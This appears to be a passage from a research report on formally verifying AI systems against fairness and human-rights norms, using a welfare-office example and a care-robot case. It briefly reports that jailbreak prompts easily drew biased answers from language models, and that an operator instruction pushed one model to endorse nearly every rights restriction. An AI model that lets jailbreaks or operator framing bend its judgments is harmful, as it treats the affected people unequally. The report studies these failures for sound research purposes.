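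Non-interference can also express equal treatment. If we treat a claimant's sex as the secret and the decision as the public output, non-interference means that sex has no effect on the decision. This is a strict form of individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get the same outcome. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) defines people as similar if they differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. It also uses a looser definition that allows small differences in the other attributes.

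The looser version cannot hold for every possible person if the system has an income limit. Suppose incomes within $10 of each other count as similar. A woman earning $500 must get the same decision as a man earning $510, who must get the same decision as a woman earning $520, and so on, until everyone gets the same decision. The strict version can be too easy to satisfy. A system that is not given a claimant's sex passes automatically, but it may still penalise a history of part-time work, which is more common among women.

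Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed in 2017, addresses this. As *COFT* (2026) summarises it, the distribution of a system's predictions must stay the same under an intervention on the protected attribute, with the hidden background factors held fixed. In Maria's case, the question is whether the office would have made the same decision if she had been a man and her work history had changed accordingly. Answering it requires a causal model of how sex affects work history. Two experts with different causal models could reach opposite verdicts on the same software, so a proof would be only as reliable as the model it assumed.

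Group fairness compares rates, such as the shares of women and men whose payments the office suspends, or how often it makes mistakes about each group. Group fairness does not guarantee how any particular person will be treated. An office could suspend payments to 10% of women and 10% of men and still treat Maria worse than a man with the same file.

### Why group measures conflict

Suppose an AI system flags claimants who seem no longer to qualify. Among the people it checks, 50% of group A and 20% of group B really do not qualify. The designer wants the same precision for both groups, meaning the share of flags that are right, and the same detection rate, meaning the share of ineligible people whom the system flags. Both are to be 80%. With 1,000 people in each group, these choices fix everything else:

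| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No longer qualify | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of the ineligible) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (80% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Still qualify | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate (wrong flags ÷ still qualify) | 20% | 5% |

An eligible person in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to get a wrong flag. With p for the share of a group that does not qualify, the general formula is:

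false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

Chouldechova derived this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p differs between groups, a system can have equal precision, detection rates and false-positive rates across them only if every flag is right or it detects nobody. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for systems that give people risk scores, and showed that the conflict remains even if one requires only approximate equality.

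No realistic system can therefore satisfy a specification that demands all three equalities. The designer could bring group A's false-positive rate down to 5% by cutting its detection rate to 20%, but the office would then miss 400 of the 500 ineligible people in that group. Whether this is better depends on how bad it is to suspend eligible people compared with paying ineligible ones. The base rates may also be misleading, for instance if the office picked the people in group A because it already suspected them.

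### What verifiers have certified

Verifying individual fairness means searching for two similar people whom a classifier treats differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that formal methods can certify that no such pair exists, but are typically limited in the size of problem they can handle. For group fairness, the survey describes a method by Boetius and colleagues (2025) that repeatedly splits the input space to compute upper and lower bounds on the relevant probabilities.

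Ma and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through a neural network instead of single values. In their small example, a protected attribute x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and another attribute x₂ between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, so each value lies between −6 and 14. The next step replaces negative values with 0, which leaves two ranges from 0 to 14. From these, the method computes a range of −1.8 to 1 for the final score. A score of 0 or more means "yes" and a lower score means "no", so this range does not show that everyone gets the same answer. The range is wider than necessary because no input can bring both neurons to 14 at once. The lowest score any input can produce is −0.6, which is still a "no", so the network does treat some similar people differently.

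They use tighter bounds of this kind to repair small networks that predict income, credit risk, reoffending or interest in a bank product. For each dataset, they picked 100 people and changed the network until they could prove that anyone similar to one of them would get the same answer as that person. For everyone else, they could only measure the effect. Averaged over the datasets and protected attributes, the share of people for whom they found a similar person with a different answer fell from 10.56% to 0.43%. In a US census dataset of 48,842 people, the remaining share for gender was 0.79%, or about 386 people.

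If two claimants count as similar only when their records differ in nothing but the sex field, an office can check every claimant instead of relying on 100 people being representative. A runtime gate can run the classifier twice for each claimant, once with each sex, and send the case to an official if the answers differ. This works for a classifier of any size, provided that it always gives the same answer to the same input. The gate doesn't detect discrimination through proxies for sex, such as part-time work.

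Language models are harder to verify because many words in a text can reveal a person's sex. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) built small models that read a sentence describing a person and predict whether that person earns more than $50,000. They tried to prove that replacing gendered words could not change the prediction. They succeeded for 90% of 50 sentences with an 8-layer model but only 12% with a 10-layer model, although both were 88% accurate. Their method never certifies an unfair prediction, but it can fail to certify a fair one, so the 10-layer model is not necessarily more biased.

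Chen and colleagues used models that represent each word with just 8 numbers, and they excluded BERT, a language model from 2018, because verifying it was intractable. They also trained their models before verification to represent gendered words almost identically. Without this training, they could not certify any sentences for the 8-layer model.

For large language models, researchers instead use statistical certificates. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) samples sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. An automatic detector judges whether the model's answers show bias, and a standard formula turns the results into bounds on the probability of unbiased answers. For example, if 50 sampled sets were all unbiased, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 93% to 100%. The method only needs to query a model, so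 it also works on closed models. Its guarantee is statistical, like the one the welfare office gets from testing 10,000 simulated cases. It holds only for the chosen distribution of prompts and depends on the detector. In the paper's experiments, adding text from known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training, easily brought out bias, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

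In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied statistical certification to privacy. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. They consider statistical certificates the strongest guarantees attainable for real-world language models, because proofs about a network's internal weights do not scale to such models.

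Other researchers try to build the guarantee into the way a model produces its output. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) presents a framework for language models that act as judges, for instance of whether somebody is suitable for a loan. The framework is meant to guarantee that any sufficiently large pattern of bias is indistinguishable from noise, without anyone having to find every source of bias. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (October 2026), Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko present a method that removes causal effects chosen by the user, such as an effect of sex on a predicted salary. They prove that, under certain causal assumptions, it can eliminate all discriminatory effects in a model of the population. This comes closer to counterfactual fairness than swapping words does, but the guarantee applies to the modelled population,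 and whether it holds for real claimants depends on the causal diagram.

### A logic of obligation for fairness

T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine temporal operators with O for "obligatory" and P for "permitted". For example, a stably fair system x satisfies □F(x), which means that x always ignores sensitive attributes. Using decisions recorded in public datasets, they checked a loan approval system and COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, against five properties each. They report that COMPAS failed three properties and the loan system two. Both failed a ban on decisions based on sensitive attributes, and both passed a rule that people must be able to appeal.

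The formulas do not support these conclusions well. For COMPAS, the ban reads:

∀i ¬P(η(i) → σ(i))

Here η(i) is true if defendant i is African-American, and σ(i) is true if COMPAS labels i a likely reoffender. In their logic, "not permitted" means "obligatory that not", and the negation of η → σ is η ∧ ¬σ. The formula therefore requires every defendant to be African-American and not to have the label. A dataset with even one white defendant violates it, however fair the system is. The intended rule is that nobody should get the label because of race. Expressing that rule requires comparing defendants, as the formula for Maria does.

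The result on appeals has a different flaw. T.V. and Rao define "may appeal" in the loan data as true for exactly the applicants whom the system rejected, so the rule holds whether or not an appeal process exists. Their treatment of explainability is also too generous. Under one axiom, a system is ethical if an external tool can explain its decisions, and under another, ethical systems are always fair, so adding an explanation tool to a biased system would make it fair. T.V. and Rao note that they checked recorded decisions, not the models' internal weights, and that their results are not claims about the deployed systems. The study mainly illustrates how wide a specification gap can be even when a solver handles the formulas correctly.

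### Can a court's judgment be automated?

Even a well-written formula may not match the legal right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that EU non-discrimination law provides no fixed property to check. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, how large a disparity is too large and which statistics to admit. Legislators left these matters open so that courts could consider each country's circumstances. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and consider its flexibility an advantage. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that fairness metrics and legal reasoning both rest on normative assumptions, which are often implicit.

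They do propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for courts. It compares a group's share of bad outcomes with its share of good ones, within categories that may explain the difference. Suppose the office suspends 30% of people on a housing benefit and 10% of people on a pension supplement, men and women alike. If women are 800 of the 1,000 housing claimants and 200 of the 1,000 pensioners, they make up 65% of those suspended and 46% of those who keep their payments. Within each benefit, the disparity disappears. A court might accept this explanation, or it might ask why the office is stricter about the benefit that mostly goes to women. The statistic cannot determine which comparison is right, and if the office offers a justification, the court must also judge whether it is good enough.

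A formal property can be useful evidence even though it isn't the whole right. A proof that the recorded sex never changes the software's decision would rule out one explanation of a disparity, and the court could then concentrate on proxies for sex and on the office's reasons. Verification can also help claimants. Wachter and colleagues worry that people may never find out that an algorithm put them at a disadvantage, and so have no starting point for a claim. A verifier provides that starting point when it finds two similar people with different outcomes.

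This reply works only if courts remain free to ask for other comparisons. Wachter and colleagues warn that fixing metrics and thresholds in code would shift power from judges to developers, and that would-be discriminators could choose whichever metric suits them. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the office could truthfully present a certificate of equal precision and equal detection even though eligible people in group A were wrongly flagged at four times the rate of eligible people in group B.

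## Rights that have to be weighed against other interests

A court that accepts an office's justification for a disparity has weighed the office's reasons against the claimants' interest in equal treatment. Most human rights involve this kind of weighing. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, gives everyone freedom of expression but lets states restrict it by law where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as public safety or health. A formula that forbids every restriction would therefore forbid some that Article 10 allows. To match the right, the formula has to forbid only unjustified restrictions, and no program can check that until somebody defines "unjustified".

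### The proportionality test

Many courts apply a proportionality test to decide whether a restriction on a right is justified. As Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, the restriction must have a legitimate goal, be suitable and necessary for reaching that goal, and have benefits that outweigh the harm to the right.

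Suppose the welfare office wants its AI to search the medical records of every family on benefits for signs of child abuse. Protecting children is a legitimate goal. The search is suitable if it finds children in danger the office would otherwise miss. It is unnecessary if the office would find just as many by searching only the records of families that a teacher or doctor has reported. If the search passes these tests, the court still has to weigh the children's safety against the families' privacy.

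Part of this can be formalized. With a for the proposed measure and A for a list of alternatives, the measure is necessary if:

¬∃b ∈ A: (benefit(b) ≥ benefit(a) ∧ intrusion(b) < intrusion(a))

Once somebody has estimated the benefits and intrusions, a solver can check whether any alternative on the list does at least as much good with less intrusion, but it cannot detect that the best alternative is missing from the list.

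### The weight formula

For the final comparison, the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, offers the weight formula. He contrasts it with subsumption, which means deducing a result from a rule and the facts. Subsumption follows the rules of logic, whereas the weight formula follows the rules of arithmetic:

balance = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line is the score for the right, and the bottom line is the score for the competing interest. I is the intensity of the harm, meaning how badly the measure would hurt the right or how badly the interest would suffer without the measure. W is the abstract weight, which is how important the right or interest is apart from this case. I and W can each be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, which can be certain (1), plausible (1/2) or not evidently false (1/4).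 The right prevails if the balance is above 1, and the competing interest does if it is below 1.

In the medical search, the harm to privacy is serious (4), privacy might have a moderate abstract weight (2), and it is certain that the search would intrude on it (1). Child abuse is a serious harm (4) and children's safety has a high abstract weight (4), but it may be only plausible that the search would prevent abuse (1/2). The two sides then tie, and the strength of the evidence decides the case:

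| How sure it is that the search protects children | Privacy | Children's safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 | Safety prevails |
| Plausible | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | Tie |
| Not evidently false | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | Privacy prevails |

On Alexy's account a tie leaves the choice to the legislature, so a law that authorized the search would stand.

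A verifier can easily prove that software does this sum correctly for all 729 combinations of the six scores, but not that "plausible" was the right grade for the evidence. It can, however, identify where a wrong grade could change the verdict. If ties go to the legislature, changing a single score by one grade can reverse the verdict in 267 of the combinations (37%). A designer could have the software send those cases to a person, and prove that no single error of one grade would reverse the verdict in the others.

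Critics doubt that the scores mean anything. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, objects that judges assign the weights themselves, so the formula does nothing to control their power. In an AI system, whoever sets the scores would have that power. *On Apples and Oranges* recalls U.S. Supreme Court Justice Scalia's objection that the image of a scale is inappropriate because the interests on the two sides are "incommensurate". Petersen, in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, replies that such criticism matters in practice only if there are convincing alternatives for resolving conflicts of values. *A Propósito de una fórmula pura* defends the comparison, arguing that one can measure gains and losses on a rational basis.

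*Una vez más* may offer the most useful criticism for verification. It argues that the laws of balancing limit a decision-maker's discretion but do not determine which interest prevails. A verifier could then check that a decision stays within those limits and leave the choice inside them to an official. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* finds that Alexy's account only partly fits the case law of Germany's constitutional court, and fits poorly where the court strikes down a statute. A specification based on Alexy's formula could therefore be least accurate in the cases where the right should prevail.

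### Absolute rights still need definitions

Because the ban on torture has no exceptions, the formula □¬torture needs no scores, but people still disagree about what counts as torture. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered five interrogation techniques that British forces had used in Northern Ireland, including hooding, loud noise and sleep deprivation. The European Commission of Human Rights had called them torture, but the Court called them only inhuman and degrading treatment, which the European Convention on Human Rights also forbids. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the Court said that acts it had once classed as inhuman and degrading treatment might count as torture in future.

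The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as requiring intent and the involvement of a public official, and it is unclear when either requirement is met if a machine acts on its own. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite an argument that existing prohibitions might sometimes fail to cover torture by AI systems.

A designer can avoid having to define harm by forbidding something broader that is easier to measure. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that for some systems, keeping a minimum distance from people may be enough to prevent harm. A robot that provably stays two metres away cannot hurt people by touching them, but this also rules out useful contact, such as helping someone out of bed. Measures that only correlate with harm are riskier. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that they may work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimizes for them.

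### A scale of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The welfare office examples are this report's own illustrations.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the medical search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI searches whatever it finds useful |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Officials look at some searches and say whether they seem acceptable |
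| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | "Respect families' privacy" |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | No search without an official's approval |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to the world | No search that a trained classifier rates as disproportionate |
| 5 | Parts that AI synthesizes and people audit | Search rules that an AI drafts and lawyers check clause by clause |
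| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | The whole law of privacy, in logic |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Privacy, child safety and every other concern, fully encoded |

The scale assumes success, so it does not measure how likely success is. A level 3 formula that works may protect people better than a level 4 formula with an unreliable classifier.

### Balancing in advance, with exceptions

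Ferrigno and colleagues propose doing the balancing before the system acts. In definitional balancing, a court resolves a conflict between rights by stating a rule that also covers future cases, while in case-by-case balancing it decides only the case in front of it. Ferrigno and colleagues treat each right as a default rule and each justified limit as a defeater, a stated condition under which the rule no longer applies.

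The reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For a family p, with ⇒ for "normally" and lower lines overriding higher ones, the office might write:

record(p) ⇒ ¬search(p)

record(p) ∧ reported(p) ⇒ search(p)

record(p) ∧ reported(p) ∧ visit_possible(p) ⇒ ¬search(p)

The AI normally leaves a family's medical record alone. If a teacher reports that a child is in danger, the AI may search the record, unless a social worker can visit the family instead. A verifier can prove that these rules never permit a search without a report. A court that later recognizes another exception can add a rule without rewriting the others.

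Ferrigno and colleagues also rank rights within a given situation. In their pandemic example, a developer trains an AI on clinical data without patients' consent because there is no time to ask. The ranking, written privacy ⊗ public_health, puts privacy first but switches to public health if the situation harms privacy. Using the data without consent harms privacy, so the logic selects public health.

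This switch doesn't test whether the harm to privacy was necessary. The formal description of the situation contains only "pandemic" and "no consent", so it fits both a developer who had no time to ask for consent and one who never tried. Whoever writes the ranking has to do the proportionality test first and put the relevant facts into the description. A small error in the formulas can also reverse the result. One published line has a stray negation, so it states that the situation does *not* harm privacy. A solver given the formulas as printed would select privacy, the opposite of what Ferrigno and colleagues conclude.

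They also suggest a score for comparing possible uses of an AI system. A use gains points for each right it selects and loses points for each right it harms, and rights higher in the ranking are worth more points. In the pandemic example, public health adds 1 and the harm to privacy subtracts 2, for a total of −1. A developer who used this score to minimize legal risk would drop the pandemic use if any other use of the system scored higher, however many lives were at stake.

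For a narrow task such as the medical search, hand-written rules of this kind are at level 3. Covering fundamental rights in general would require level 6. If a neural network decided whether a situation harms privacy, the specification would be at level 4. Ferrigno and colleagues leave a complete formal model and algorithms for future work.

### Predicting the court

Bajgar and Horenovsky define compliance by the decisions of an adjudication system, so they want AI systems to predict those decisions before acting, instead of relying on a written specification of how to balance rights against other interests. *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) uses the European Court of Human Rights as an example. The predictor could learn from case law, statutes, legal commentary and direct feedback. It would estimate the likelihood and severity of any rights violation a plan might cause.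 The system would block plans above a risk threshold and discourage riskier plans below it. The threshold cannot be zero, because almost every action carries some risk.

A runtime gate could enforce such a threshold τ:

□(act(a) → risk(a) ≤ τ)

This is a level 4 specification, with a logical formula on the outside and a learned estimate inside. A proof would show that the gate never lets through an action with an estimated risk above τ, but not that the estimates are right. Bajgar and Horenovsky would ideally like formal guarantees that limit the estimates' errors. A model that reads the Convention and makes its own judgments, without the outer formula, is at level 2.

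They also propose a penalty for violations in systems that learn from rewards. If R is the most reward the system can earn from its task, and it should respect a right with probability at least p, they set the penalty at R/p. This appears to be a mistake. For p = 99%, the penalty is only 1.01 × R, so a plan that earns the full reward would still be worthwhile with a 98% chance of violating the right. Dividing R by the tolerated chance of a violation, 1%, gives a penalty of 100 × R, and the plan is then worthwhile only if that chance is below 1%. A verifier would confirm a correct implementation of either formula, so it would not catch such a mistake.

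Prediction has the advantage of giving an answer in situations that no drafter foresaw, and the answer can change when the court's views do. But Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that a court's decisions may also depend on which judges hear the case. When human rights seem to conflict with other law, they want the AI to ask people for advice or refrain from acting. In the medical search, refraining could leave a child in danger. Under their proposal, this failure to help would not be a violation, because AI systems are bound only to negative rights. But inaction is not a safe default for a guardian AI whose job is to protect people.

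### Proving the procedure and leaving the merits to people

In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (2026), Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran of Google call for rules that stop AI agents from settling conflicts between rights on their own. The rules would refer an agent to case law, for instance, or to frameworks that suit the local context. A stricter version gives the decision to a person:

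□(search(p) → ONCE authorized(p))

Here authorized(p) means that an official or court has approved the search and recorded reasons under each step of the proportionality test. Existing tools can verify this level 3 specification. The official or court still decides whether the search is proportionate, and may weigh the interests badly or approve every request.

The gate also has to identify which actions need approval. Opening a medical record is easy to recognize, but an AI that infers abuse from a family's spending might intrude just as much without opening any record. The designer could require approval for broad types of action, including any inference about a family's health, though this would mean more work for officials. To set priorities, Vazquez Llorente and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to harms that are hard to undo. A death, for example, cannot be undone, unlike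 a financial error, which money can usually make up for.

### How well models recognize violations

A learned predictor inherits the errors of the model behind it. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), a 2016 system predicted European Court of Human Rights decisions with 79% accuracy on 584 cases, half of them violations. Critics pointed to the small sample and got lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to more cases. Neural networks later reached up to 82% on 11,000 cases, but more recent work with 20,000 cases reported more modest results.

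In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent free-expression cases as the Court had written them. On 22 cases, the model predicted the outcome correctly 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation", which means never finding a restriction justified, would have scored 77%, only one fewer correct case than the model's best result.

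Three senior law students also compared the model's reasoning with the Court's. The model nearly always went through the right legal steps, but the students found its treatment of proportionality the weakest part. In a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Türkiye, the Court accepted that checking large numbers of them for hidden messages would overburden prison staff, which the model missed. The students rated the reasoning almost as highly when the prediction was wrong (4.20 out of 5) as when it was right (4.27), so a convincing explanation was not a sign of a correct answer. Three other AI models graded the same answers, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students', so a developer can't safely replace the human graders with models.

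*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented scenarios about the right to water. Overall accuracy was 58% for Gemini 3, 54% for GPT-5 and 51% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models were better at naming the relevant legal rule (72% to 77%) than at identifying the kind of violation (47% to 71%, depending on the question). They came close to the reference ranking of the applicable rules in only 18% to 24% of cases, although the pass mark was strict. The benchmark is still a pilot. Experts had reviewed only six of its nine scenarios, and the two people who graded the proposed remedies agreed hardly more often than by chance.

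Many models judged the same restrictions on rights differently depending on the language of the question, which should not affect whether a restriction is justified. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, and translated them into seven more languages. Another model scored the responses of eleven models from 1 (strongly reject the limitation) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Most endorsed the limits more strongly in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, averaged 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

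The operator's instructions mattered even more. When Samway and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to defend government authority, its average rose from 2.3 to nearly 5, so it endorsed almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. A government that controlled a guardian AI's instructions could therefore alter some models' verdicts without changing the specification. The missing requirement, like equal treatment, is a hyperproperty: two runs with the same facts must give the same verdict, whatever the language and the operator's instructions. Developers can test this on many pairs of runs, but nobody can yet prove it for a large language model.

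Vazquez Llorente and colleagues found that a model's judgment also depends on the list of harms it uses. In one simulated case, an AI agent wrongly told a user that a surgical suture was patentable. A model applying a list of AI risks drawn from government and company policies criticized the agent for giving advice in a regulated field. When it applied a list based on human rights, it also noted that a patent could limit patients' access to treatment.

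Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and may do better. But even an accurate predictor of the Court would not necessarily work well in a welfare office. The cases that reach the Court are unusual, and judges have already established the facts. The office's AI would have to handle routine cases and establish the facts itself.

### Can a formula fix what a right means?

Some legal philosophers would object to all three approaches because they doubt that anyone can fix the meaning of a legal rule in advance. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal language has an open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy electric one. Hart thought lawmakers could not eliminate such borderline cases, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts or decide in advance what they would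 want in each. In the welfare office, a borderline case might be whether software conducts a search when it scans medical records without showing them to any person.

One reply is to let the AI act only in clear cases and refer the rest to people. Dalrymple and colleagues mention tools that could help with this, such as using several specifications at once and having an AI look for cases where two of them disagree. If one definition of "search" covers the automated scan and another doesn't, the office learns about the problem before any family is affected. But this method misses cases that every written definition gets wrong, like the heating supplement that nobody in New Zealand had thought to exempt.

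W. B. Gallie went further in 1956, arguing that some concepts, such as democracy, are essentially contested. People on each side have serious arguments about what the concept requires, and neither evidence nor clearer language will end the dispute. Jeremy Waldron has applied the idea to the rule of law, and thinks that arguing about such concepts can improve people's understanding of them. Bajgar and Horenovsky quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who observed that even rights against murder and rape leave room for disagreement over interpretation. Anyone who chooses a definition of "dignity" or "privacy" for use in a proof is taking a side in a dispute of this kind.

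The best reply is that courts have to take a side too. They give one authoritative answer, which people can follow while still arguing that it is wrong. An AI that follows the court's answer needs no theory of dignity. This works as long as the court keeps hearing new arguments. If offices avoid whatever the AI predicts the court would condemn, and claimants drop the cases it predicts they would lose, fewer disputes will reach the judges who could change the law. An AI relying on the case law of 1978 might have discouraged the kind of claim the Court accepted in *Selmouni*.

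Mireille Hildebrandt and Laurence Diver, who write about law and computer code, are concerned with the people a rule is applied to. Hildebrandt argues in *Law as Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2018) that legal protection depends on being able to contest how others interpret a rule. Written law leaves room for this because its words have to be interpreted. Diver warns in *Digisprudence* that code can impose its designer's interpretation immediately, leaving no chance to object before the rule is applied. On this view, a proof could make things worse by guaranteeing that the software always applies the designer's interpretation.

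However, a published formula may be easier to contest than the unwritten habits of caseworkers. A claimants' organization could read the rules for medical searches and challenge them before the office runs a single one. Designers can also verify parts of contestability itself. The open-review formula already keeps payments going while a claimant's objection is pending. A further formula can let the reviewer reject the rule as well as correct the facts:

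□(ONCE set_aside(r, c) → ¬apply(r, c))

Once a court or official has set aside rule r in case c, the software no longer applies r in that case. Changing the rule for everyone else requires amending the specification.

This gives claimants an argument that could win, but they still have to persuade somebody to accept it. The office could help by stating in each decision which terms in the formula are open to interpretation, such as "search", which may or may not include a scan by software.

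## Turning legal text into rules a computer can check

Before a solver can check a rule about searches, someone has to decide whether a scan by software counts as a search. Writing any norm as a formula involves many such decisions, and engineers may make them without noticing that they are deciding legal questions. Much of the specification gap arises at this stage.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process for making these decisions deliberately. They call the norms SLEEC norms, after the initials in the title. The process has five stages:

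1. Designers list what the system can perceive and do.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others turn general principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. A program checks the rules for conflicts and other defects.
4. Engineers build the rules into the system's training data and into a runtime gate.
5. A verifier checks whether a model of the design obeys the rules.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the team cannot fix the problem, it cancels the system, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

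### A fall, a fire and a refusal

Their example is a prototype care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook at home, and calls emergency support after a fall or a fire. The robot should respect the person's autonomy, but it has no sensor for autonomy. In stage 2 the team therefore picks a proxy, something the robot can detect that stands in for the principle. Here the proxy is assent, which the robot checks by asking and listening. Two of the resulting rules are:

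- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

The part after "unless" is a defeater. With time counted in minutes, the rules become:

□(smoke → ◇[0,2] call)

□((fall ∧ assent) → ◇[0,4] call)

□((fall ∧ ¬assent) → □[0,4] ¬call)

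The translation has already lost some of the law's meaning. A person's right to refuse help has become a four-minute ban, after which the robot may call an ambulance against the person's wishes.

The word "unless" can also be mistranslated. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Ana might still attend remotely if she is in Rome, so they translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens if B is true. An engineer who reads it as "A exactly when not B" adds a prohibition on A when B is true, which is not in the original text.

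Under another rule in this literature, a nursing-home robot opens the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces "unless" with a chain of if-then-else steps to avoid ambiguity. As printed, however, the new version starts by checking whether the user is dressed and omits the condition that the user asked, so a robot that followed it literally would open the curtains for every dressed user.

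They also turn vague words into numbers. In their example, a top scores 0.4, trousers score 0.5, and the user counts as dressed at 0.8 or above. A user in a T-shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and so counts as dressed, while a user in trousers alone does not. Only the user can say whether this threshold is right.

A formula can also leave the vague word as it is. *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2026) proposes that every routing decision for a self-driving car should come with an explanation e for which comprehensible(e) is true. A solver treats "comprehensible" as just a label, so a developer could satisfy the formula by attaching it to every explanation. The paper uses the term "certification theatre" for systems that meet formal requirements without addressing people's concerns.

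### What a rule checker finds

The robot's two rules conflict. Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids calling until minute 4. A model checker finds this conflict automatically. Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot at least one minute to call after any alarm that follows the fall. But the person's refusal then prevents a call for only one minute, even when there is no fire.

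The fall rule is also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, and the rule treats the lack of assent as a refusal. The robot must not call for four minutes, and nothing requires it to call later. The team therefore adds a condition, "responsive", which the robot tests by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. The revised fall rule is:

□((fall ∧ (assent ∨ ¬responsive)) → ◇[0,4] call)

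□((fall ∧ ¬assent ∧ responsive) → □[0,1] ¬call)

Rule checkers look for four main kinds of defect:

| Defect | Meaning | Example from the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the system cannot obey all the rules | "Suspend on day 14 if staff have read no reply" and "Never suspend while a reply is unread" |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule changes nothing | "No suspension within 7 days of notice" next to the same rule with 14 days |
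| Insufficiency | The system can obey every rule and still cause a listed harm | The office cuts a payment to one cent |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the system is supposed to do | "No suspension without the claimant's agreement" |

Such defects are common. In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a doctor and two engineers, wrote 233 rules for various systems. The checker found 40 problems, or about one for every six rules. But it can detect insufficiency only if somebody has listed the harm, and over-restriction only if somebody has listed the function. If nobody had thought of the unconscious person, the original fall rule would have passed.

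### From the rules to the design

Meaning can also get lost after the team has agreed on the rules. In describing stage 4, Calinescu and colleagues write of a gate that blocks the emergency call after a fall unless the person assents or a smoke alarm is also sounding. Taken literally, this description omits the new condition, so the unconscious person again gets no help. The wording may only be loose, but a programmer who followed it would build the wrong gate.

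In stage 5, a verifier compares a model of the robot's design with the rules. In the example, the engineers had inadvertently made the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verifier returns this counterexample:

robot fetches ingredients → person falls → 3 minutes pass → robot abandons the task → 2 minutes pass → person assents → robot calls emergency support

The call comes five minutes after the fall, one minute too late. Testers might easily have missed the delay, because it occurs only if the person falls while the robot is busy.

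### Robodebt

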